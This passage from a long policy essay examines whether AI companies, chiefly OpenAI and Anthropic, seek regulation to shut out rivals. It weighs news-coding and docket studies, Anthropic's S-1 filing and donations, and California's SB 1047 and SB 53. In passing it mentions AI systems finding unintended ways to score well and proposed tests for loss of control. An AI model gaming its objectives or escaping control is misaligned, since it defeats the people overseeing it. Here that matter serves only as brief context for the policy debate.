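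Public arguments raise a similar problem. The team found what it considered justifications for capture in 49 of the 100 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). The team included these arguments because industry can shape what officials and the public regard as reasonable. The arguments also seldom appeared alone. For every instance of influence on public debate, the same articles contained an average of 1.2 instances from the other categories. The team also recorded governments repeating the industry's framing.

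All this is worth documenting, and an official who repeats a company's phrases may well have taken them from the company. But some regulation does stifle innovation, and the only way to know whether a particular rule does is to examine it. Anyone who classes the argument as a justification for capture without doing so assumes that it is wrong. Wallach made the same complaint about cultural capture. Several of the 27 mechanisms have names that raise the same problem. A reader cannot apply "playing victim" without first deciding that the company's complaint is unfounded, or "ethics washing" without first deciding that its concern for safety is hollow.

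The breadth of the list also makes each match less informative. The readers found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles (85 per cent). But companies would publicly criticise rules and dispute their legal duties whether or not they had captured anyone, so most of these matches are weak evidence of capture. It would be useful to apply the same list to news about a policy fight that the industry clearly lost. If the mechanisms appeared about as often there, finding them would be very little evidence of capture.

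For the first part of the three-part test, the researchers cite the public's wish for regulation, including a British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Carpenter and Moss would allow a model based on what voters want, but a general wish for regulation does not determine what a particular rule should contain. The second part requires a rule that changed. The researchers mention a promising candidate, the claim that drafters diluted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at each stage, but they did not test that claim in their coding of news articles. Most of their evidence concerns the third part, and it is more about what companies did than what they intended or achieved.

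### Who supplies evidence to American agencies?

Tran and colleagues tested whether companies' public comments on AI contain more evidence than anyone else's. One might expect this if companies gain influence by overwhelming agencies with technical material, as Wagner's account of information capture suggests. They gathered comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, which are agencies' files on proposed rules or requests for information. They included only dockets to which the agency had responded in some way, such as with a report or guidance. After removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used language models to help extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

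Longer comments cite more sources, so the study compared commenters at equal length. It estimated that a comment of typical length cites about four sources if it comes from a business, nearly seven if it comes from a trade association or coalition, and about nine or ten if it comes from a government body, a civil society group or a university. Only individuals cite fewer than businesses do. Universities cite research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times. Trade associations and coalitions cite legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving some of the legal argument to groups that represent them.

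The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had done in submissions on public health, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. The concern that commenters are feeding agencies their own research therefore applies more to particular organisations, some of them critics of the industry, than to businesses as a group.

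These results count against the idea that businesses dominate agencies through the evidence in their public comments, but they do not rule out every version of it. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, and a comparison at equal length cannot show whether their comments were longer. Citations are also an imperfect measure of useful information. A developer could describe its own safety tests in detail without citing anything, and regulators might value that more than a list of articles. The researchers excluded supplementary attachments, so a technical report submitted with a comment would not have counted either.

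One study of comments on AI policy goes further than its data when it interprets the commenters' roles. It calls civil society groups "honest brokers", who bring in varied evidence that keeps policy options open, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow the options. But the study did not record which policies each comment supported, and a group can cite court rulings, research and government reports that all favor the same bill. The study also suggests that industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since businesses cite so little evidence themselves. That is possible, but a company could sincerely want better evidence and still write a poorly referenced letter.

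The study does not try to show that policy shifted. Many of the dockets have not led to regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues also note that companies have much greater advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, none of which the study measured.

Their main result fits what the experts had said two years earlier. Information overload came up in only one of the 17 interviews, while information management, including the worry that companies withhold important facts about their models, came up in nine. Public comments are poor evidence of such withholding, because a company that hid its worst test results and a company with nothing to hide might both submit short comments with few citations.

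## Does an AI company's gain from regulation show that it wants protection from rivals?

The studies so far have mostly concerned companies that resist rules, but public debate is more often about companies that ask for them. In 2023, critics mostly accused OpenAI of seeking regulation to protect itself from rivals. Since 2025, they have mostly accused Anthropic.

The critics begin with compliance costs, which can be about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A developer with revenue of $60 billion would spend 0.03 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. If the start-up gives up, the developer has one fewer competitor.

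A law can also demand something that only some companies can do, such as switching off a model if a regulator withdraws permission. A developer can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, because it cannot take them back.

Companies can also create demand for such laws. Frightened voters ask for regulation, and a warning about AI is especially convincing when it comes from the head of a company that builds it. Officials who then want to write rules are likely to ask the same company for advice. The company may end up having inspired and helped to draft a law that its cheaper competitors cannot afford to obey.

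Companies can gain protection from rivals through regulation without anyone lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both favored laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023 and cast some chief executives as bootleggers. One person could also be both, since people easily believe in a danger when they profit from the remedy.

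A company's gain from regulation is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but large developers could profit in the same way from necessary rules. Critics need evidence that would look different if the rules were necessary.

### From licensing to Anthropic's finances

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed that a Senate subcommittee consider a licensing agency with the power to revoke licenses as well as grant them. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

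Some of the objections came up at the same hearing. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who supported an agency, warned that a heavy regulatory burden could keep out small companies while achieving little. Senator Josh Hawley thought that industries usually capture the agencies that supervise them, and wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules on particular uses of AI. By October, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had suggested that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

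Congress never created the agency, so Altman's proposal was at most an attempt at capture, and his later conduct does not fit that charge very well. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be disastrous. By then OpenAI had more rivals and far more revenue to protect, so if he had wanted licensing as protection, he should have wanted it more. He may have calculated that licensing would now delay OpenAI more than it hindered anyone else. The reversal is equally hard to reconcile with the view that he thought licenses necessary for safety, because the models had become much more capable.

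On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups. His post gave no evidence for either claim. The second is easier to check and looks exaggerated. Colorado, for example, passed a law on discrimination by automated systems in 2024, the year before Anthropic endorsed California's law on transparency for AI developers.

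Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the White House. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises it as the claim that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily obey. Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay. On the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker added that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Baker's account is hearsay from unnamed people. Even if Amodei did say it, expecting Anthropic to dominate the economy would not show that he planned to achieve this through regulation.

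In October 2026, Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly", a market with only a few sellers, unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the figures give this argument some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. If cheap competitors forced prices down, Anthropic could struggle to pay.

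Anthropic was not in immediate trouble, however. Mowshowitz reports that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The commitments also give Anthropic a reason to fear regulation. Any law that delays the next model can hurt a company that has to keep growing, and Anthropic's largest competitors, OpenAI and Google, could afford to comply with the same law. Anthropic's finances therefore explain why it would like less competition, but they don't show that it sees regulation as the way to get it.

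Share prices may show whether investors expect a company to gain from regulation. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for strict federal rules (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*). One day's price proves very little, and a proper test would follow several companies' shares over the life of a bill. If investors thought the bill protected established developers, shares in all of those developers should rise whenever it became more likely to pass, and shares in companies with cheaper models should fall. That would be good evidence that the large developers stood to gain, but it would not show what they wanted.

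### How Clark and Amodei replied

Clark found Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could benefit the whole industry. Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard, he said, and backed the California law only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine.

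Clark also hoped that modest rules now would prevent a "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" like the one he thought nuclear power had faced. This is a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one. Olney made a similar argument to the railroads, but he was counting on weak supervision. If modest AI rules worked, the public would gain along with the companies. But if their main effect was to prevent stronger rules that the public needed, the right charge would be corrosive capture, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

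Amodei answered in a statement the following week that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. That reasoning holds for a start-up that builds a legal research tool on Anthropic's models, but not for one that trains a cheaper model of its own, which is the kind of company the accusation is about.

In August 2026, according to Kahn, he gave a fuller reply, saying that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He thought it too simple to believe, as some people in Silicon Valley do, that all regulation leads to capture, or to see it as a check on corporate power, as people elsewhere tend to. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also wanted to leave room for models with published weights while dealing with their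 particular risks.

Kahn concedes that large companies find it easier to comply with regulation, but he points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that diners are better off with the rules. This is a sound reason not to infer capture from uneven compliance costs. It gives weaker grounds for predicting that AI regulation would preserve competition, because far fewer people can afford to train a frontier model than to open a restaurant, and losing one competitor matters more when there are only a handful.

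### Evidence of what the companies intended

A company that asks for regulation may be worried about AI, or it may want protection from rivals. It may also be worried and still prefer, among the rules that would reduce the danger, those that suit it best. Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook this mixed case because they argue as if sincerity would settle the matter. On the looser reading of Carpenter and Moss's test, sincerity does not rule out capture, because executives who fear AI can still push for a rule that harms the public. Motive is worth investigating mainly because a company that wants protection is more likely to slant its technical advice.

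One way to investigate is to look at what people said before they had anything to gain. In early 2015, several months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. That work led to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with colleagues while at Google.

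Neither man could have been protecting a company that did not yet exist, so they probably did not invent their fears to shut out competitors. The 2016 paper, though, deals with technical faults, such as systems that find unintended ways to score well, and contains little about regulation. Amodei's testimony to the Senate in July 2023 is more relevant. He asked for testing and auditing of powerful models when Anthropic was much smaller than Google and well behind OpenAI, so a fixed cost would have been a greater burden for Anthropic than for either of them. A purely selfish company might have done the same if it expected to grow quickly. If the mixed explanation is right, the early fears were real, but we should expect to find proposals whose details moved closer to the company's interests as it grew.

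The timing of later changes is harder to interpret. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the risks were uncertain, but that it was time for binding regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted measures including mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and predicts fresh accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. A month earlier, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Because AI models had grown more powerful while the company had gained more to protect, a call for stricter rules at that point could reflect either concern about danger or a wish for protection from rivals.

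#### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, before it sells shares to the public. The S-1 describes the company's business and the risks to it. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. If the company expected regulation to protect it from rivals, investors would be obvious people to tell.

In passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had advocated rules that could increase its compliance burdens, limit how it develops and releases products, or "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also wrote that regulators could use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". Any rule can be expensive, but a company seeking protection would want its rivals to bear more of the cost, and these passages describe roughly the opposite.

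A selfish company would write mostly the same passages as a sincere one, because they come from a section that lists what might go wrong. Lawyers write such sections so that investors cannot later complain that nobody warned them, and they have no reason to include possible gains. The word "could" also commits the company to very little. The passages are still slightly better evidence than a press release, because a company can be liable for a misleading filing. One that privately expected large gains from regulation would run some risk by mentioning only the costs.

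The filing is more useful as a check on whether Anthropic tells investors the same thing it tells the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics would have had a very strong case if it had warned the public of catastrophe but told investors there was nothing to worry about. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In process-tracing terms, the charge that the warnings are meant only for the public has failed a hoop test, though not by a wide margin.

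Lansing suspects a different selfish motive. She reads the filing as a reminder that the company's concern with catastrophe has more incentive than ethics behind it, and Anthropic did tell investors that any safety incident could badly damage its business. An accident at a rival might also damage it, if customers or governments turned against AI in general. A company could therefore want safety rules for everyone out of pure self-interest, without wanting to keep rivals out. That interest matches the public's, at least where the rules prevent accidents.

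The company's legal form also complicates the argument from profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A vehicle that the founders control will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so the founders can give up profit without much fear that other shareholders will remove them. This does not show that they do give up profit, and they have a great deal of money in the company themselves.

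#### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). The company said the group could not use the money to influence elections. But the restriction may free other donors' money for campaigns, since the group also supports political committees that back candidates. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

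The donations are the kind of deliberate action that the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test requires, but they reveal little about motive. Anthropic said it made the July gift because AI models, including its own, had become more powerful and more dangerous (Axios, 2026). A company that wanted protection could give the same explanation. The $40 million also wasn't much of a sacrifice, since Anthropic earned that amount in about five hours during the third quarter.

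How the group uses the money is more informative. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's priorities, which include more public visibility into AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them. Export controls most clearly benefit Anthropic commercially, because they hold back Chinese developers that compete with it by offering cheap models. But many people with no stake in Anthropic accept the national security rationale for these controls. Visibility rules are harder to explain as protection because they bind Anthropic itself. If Anthropic's concern is sincere, it should fund the whole list and keep doing so even if one item starts to hurt the company. If it is acting from self-interest, it should lose interest in that item. If its motives are mixed,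 it might keep funding the group while pressing it to change its priorities.

Other donors also funded this program. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift was less than a quarter of the total. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that political donations by workers at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, aligned with Anthropic's side rather than with their own leadership. These workers understand the technology and gain nothing when Anthropic takes OpenAI's customers. Their donations suggest that people in the industry can want regulation for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's success, though OpenAI workers might also profit from a rule that protected every leading developer.

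### Does supporting costly rules prove sincerity?

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more. A company might therefore ask for expensive rules without believing in them, although Anthropic's defenders argue that it would not.

Let c be what a rule would cost the company, g what the company would gain from the rule's effect on its rivals, and v the value its leaders put on reducing the danger, expressed in money. Ignoring politics for a moment, the company will support the rule if

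v + g > c

Suppose a rule would cost an AI company $100 million. If the company would also win $300 million of business from weakened rivals, it would support the rule even if its leaders cared nothing for safety. If it would win only $40 million and still supported the rule, its leaders must value the safety at more than $60 million. Support for a costly rule is therefore evidence of sincerity only when the company would gain less from weakened rivals than the rule would cost it, and companies' defenders seldom try to show this.

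Supporting a bill is also much cheaper than obeying it. Let p be the amount by which the company's support raises the chance that the bill passes, and b the value of the good reputation it earns by speaking up, whether or not the bill passes. The company will then support the bill if

p × (v + g − c) + b > 0

A selfish company could support a rule that would cost it $500 million and give it no advantage over rivals. If its support makes the rule only one percentage point more likely, the expected cost of that support is $5 million, so a reputation gain of $10 million would make it worthwhile. This could be the case for Anthropic's most recent proposals, which met with a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes how such gains arise, writing that many recruits joined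 Anthropic because of some responsible practice and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way.

The reputation can also cost money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its policy positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts. President Trump had publicly attacked Amodei the month before. A company that wanted favors from the federal government would have reason not to antagonize it, though it might hope for a friendlier government later or concentrate on the states.

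Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better example of a cost the company paid. Nolan reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, because it had refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal left government business open to rivals, so it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for a stated principle. It is much weaker evidence about their proposals for regulation, which would bind their rivals too.

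Critics also need to explain why OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a political group that generally opposes strict AI regulation. If strict rules protected every large developer, OpenAI's leaders should want them too. Perhaps the rules would not protect large developers, or perhaps they would favor Anthropic in particular, because it already does much of what they would require.

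This second possibility supports a stronger accusation than the usual one about size. Suppose a law requires two equally large developers to admit outside evaluators, and one has already done so. That developer then has to change almost nothing, while its rival has to change a good deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) announced a commitment to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. But a developer that believed evaluators prevent disasters would also adopt them first and then ask for a law. If evaluators do prevent disasters, the public benefits when the law stops developers from gaining an advantage by doing without them.

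### Exemptions for small companies

Amodei's other main defense is that many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models. This answers the crudest form of the charge, because a law cannot crush a start-up that it does not cover.

Exempting small companies does not rule out every way a law could protect frontier developers from rivals. The company most likely to threaten a frontier developer is one about to become a frontier developer itself, and it loses the exemption just as it gets there. Suppose a law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and costs every other company $20 million a year. A company that grew from $490 million to $510 million would spend all of its added revenue on compliance. Some companies might delay their growth or sell themselves to a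 larger one. The obstacle would be modest, since $20 million is only 4 per cent of revenue at the threshold and small compared with a training run that costs $1 billion. It would be more serious if the law caused long delays, so Sacks's prediction about queues needs a separate answer.

Who qualifies for an exemption based on training costs also changes with the technology. A fixed dollar limit will bring more companies under the law if training becomes more expensive, and may leave out models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover if training becomes cheaper. An exemption for small companies does not help a large one that publishes its models' weights. Amodei said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models, but whether a law does so depends on what it requires of a developer once other people are running the model.

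It also matters who asked for the exemption, because a legislator may have insisted on it, or a company may have accepted it to reduce opposition. If drafts showed that Anthropic had asked for a higher threshold than legislators were offering, that would be good evidence that it did not want to exclude small competitors. If they showed that it had tried to lower the threshold without a safety reason, the exemption could no longer be used to defend it against that charge.

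### The accusers' own interests

Several of the accusers have money at stake. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, and Andreessen's firm owns part of OpenAI. Baker is also an investor. When LeCun accused his employer's competitors, his employer was giving away its model weights.

Critics' financial interests are a good reason to discount what they assert without evidence, such as Baker's report of a remark he did not hear himself, but not arguments that anyone can check. Compliance costs would burden small companies more even if everyone who said so owned shares in one. Defenders who dismiss Sacks because of his investments are using the same kind of inference they reject when he applies it to Anthropic. That inference would also refute Amodei's replies, because he has a financial interest too.

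Not all the skeptics share those interests or Sacks's dislike of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative outlet, asks in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* who would benefit most from Amodei's proposed rules. One can share Karpf's and Noah's concern without deciding whether Amodei is sincere, because a sincere company may still write rules that suit it.

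### What would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would come from cases in which safety and protection call for different choices.

| Situation | If the company wants protection | If it is worried about AI | If both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful safety rule would hurt it more than its rivals | Opposes the rule or stays silent | Supports the rule | Supports the aim but tries to even out the cost |
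| Two rules are equally safe, and one is easier on new competitors | Prefers the harder rule | Accepts either | Prefers the harder rule and gives safety reasons |
| It falls behind its rivals | Drops rules that now favor them | Keeps its position | Keeps its position but changes the details |
| Research shows that a danger is smaller than it feared | Keeps asking for the rule | Asks to relax the rule | Is slow to accept the research |
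| A court obtains its internal policy memos | They discuss competitors | They discuss risks | They discuss both |

A company may be silent about a rule just because its staff were busy, and worried executives may mention competitors in a memo because they want to know who will oppose them. Several results pointing the same way would be more convincing than any one alone.

Anthropic's latest proposals include a possible test of the first kind. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He appeared to be asking the government to restrict what his company had told investors it needed.

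How much Anthropic would lose depends on how the limit works. A fixed cap on capability would hurt the leading company, which would have to stop at the cap while the others caught up. A limit on how fast each company could improve would slow everyone down, but the leader could stay ahead. In his September essay, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress and said that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

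A worried executive might have good reasons to choose a limit on the rate of progress, since rivals are more likely to accept it and nobody knows where a safe ceiling would be. Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone is just as ambiguous, because its rivals could overtake it and the world might be no safer. But a leader's support for a rule that preserves its position cannot show that it is willing to give that position up. Anthropic could provide much better evidence by supporting a limit that applied to the most capable developer first and let the others catch up.

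## Did AI companies change the state laws in California and New York?

Changes to a bill are easier to document than a company's motives. California publishes each amended version of a bill, and companies' letters to legislators often become public, so anyone can compare what a company asked for with how the bill changed. A match does not prove that the company caused the change or that the change harmed the public.

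That last judgment depends on what the law is for. Someone who fears weak safety rules might think a law serves the public if it lets the state stop dangerous practices before they cause a catastrophe. That view would be wrong if officials could not recognise such practices in time. Someone who fears that rules will hold back innovation might think a law should deter catastrophes while burdening people who build and share AI as little as possible. If this person is relying on the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe, they would be wrong if that threat did not make developers careful.

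### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against harms such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against such harms, and to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as one.

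The bill changed a good deal before Anthropic made its formal request. By June it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and some modified versions of them. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes other amendments that made the bill stricter by requiring outside audits from 2028 and removing an exemption for models that developers judged to be harmless.

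On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It wanted companies to choose their own precautions and to share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the legislature passed in August gave Anthropic some of what it wanted.

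| Anthropic's request in July | Text passed in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a nine-member board remained and another agency would write rules for auditors |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines on developers mostly limited to actual harm or an imminent threat, but courts could still issue orders earlier |
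| Consider the quality of the safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Publish safety plans, with redactions | Adopted |
| Remove a rule requiring uniform public prices for computing power and AI models | Removed |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to problems with the safety plan | Kept broader, and still covered contractors |

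The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced the bill. Anthropic addressed its letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, which amended the bill about three weeks later. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that the changes followed Anthropic's suggestions, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of them.

But other people wanted some of the same changes. In June, Wiener had already promised the privacy committee that he would keep working on enforcement. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source AI, questioned the "reasonable assurance" standard, and the final bill required "reasonable care" instead. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that developers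 could go to jail, a fear that arose from the perjury clause, which was not in the final bill. Pluribus News noted that dropping the new division would probably make the bill cheaper, which is a normal concern for an appropriations committee. None of this explains why the pricing rule disappeared, so Anthropic's letter is a better explanation for that change.

Someone who worries that these changes harmed the public by weakening the rules would object most to the limit on fines. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, and the state usually could not collect it until something had gone wrong or was about to. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so officials might require useless ones, whereas liability would give developers a reason to find out what worked.

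Liability deters too little when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $1 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can pay no more than that, so its expected liability is only $50 million, and if it cares only about money, it will not spend more than $50 million to remove the risk. This favors earlier enforcement, if officials know what to enforce. Someone who fears burdens on innovation doubts that they do, and would consider the same amendment an improvement.

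The pricing rule had little to do with catastrophes, so neither of them would object much to its removal. But someone who wanted the bill to protect competition might, because the rule also prohibited anticompetitive conduct in setting prices. Anthropic's request to remove it looks self-interested, since the company sold access to its models and bought computing power from Amazon and Google, which were also its investors. The same letter's request to publish safety plans probably served the public, because publishing them helped outsiders judge Anthropic as well as its rivals.

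### Who caused the veto?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In June 2024 Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill required companies to meet standards that "don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta gave away its own models' weights, so its concern was commercial as well as public. Google warned legislators that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup.

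OpenAI (2024) sent its letter on 21 August, after the amendments. It supported the aim of safe development and some of the bill's provisions, but argued that frontier AI raised national security questions that the federal government should handle. In effect, it was asking for the bill to fail. It proposed no changes to particular clauses, so there is no requested wording to look for in the final text.

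On the same day, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had earlier refused to support the bill, and it still did not ask him to sign. Lansing contrasts Anthropic's public opposition to SB 1047 with its support for the weaker law that followed, but leaves out this letter.

Newsom (2024) explained the veto by arguing that the bill could create "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did see a role for California, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". This contradicts OpenAI's main argument, so he did not simply adopt the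 company's position.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 probably don't fully explain his decision. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models. If that focus had been his main objection to SB 1047, he should have objected again. More plausibly, he thought SB 1047 was too strict. That view fits what the companies wanted, but he had warned against overregulation at a public event in May 2024, before Meta and OpenAI sent their letters.

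He was also under pressure from people outside the large AI companies. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress, who asked for a veto. In a letter of 19 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), they acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems". A group of trade associations and think tanks also asked for a veto (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*).

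These causes are not fully independent of the companies. Start-ups that build on Meta's free models share its interest in keeping them available, and companies may have lobbied the members of Congress. But many researchers and founders could have opposed the bill without encouragement. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes the campaign group Accountable Tech, which called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". The veto gave several of these companies what they had asked for, but it is unclear whether Newsom would have signed the bill without their lobbying. His staff's recommendations and records of meetings between May and September would be much better evidence than the veto message.

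### SB 53 and the missing audits

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents and to protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Wiener introduced it as a much smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing service. Meanwhile, Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend an approach to frontier AI. Its leaders were Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose study of tobacco regulation was discussed earlier as a disputed example of capture. The group published its report in June 2025. In July, Wiener expanded the bill to require safety plans and incident reports. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said these additions drew on the group's report.

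The expanded bill left out liability for harm caused by AI models. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener ended one announcement with "No liability." The veto is an obvious explanation, since he needed a bill that Newsom would sign. So who weakened SB 53 depends partly on who caused the veto. If the companies did, they also helped weaken SB 53, even if nobody at the companies suggested any of its wording.

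SB 53 only partly matches Anthropic's earlier requests. It allows 15 days for most incident reports, as Anthropic had wanted for SB 1047, and lets developers design their own safety plans. But it is weaker than the company's 2024 proposal, which would also have made developers liable when a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

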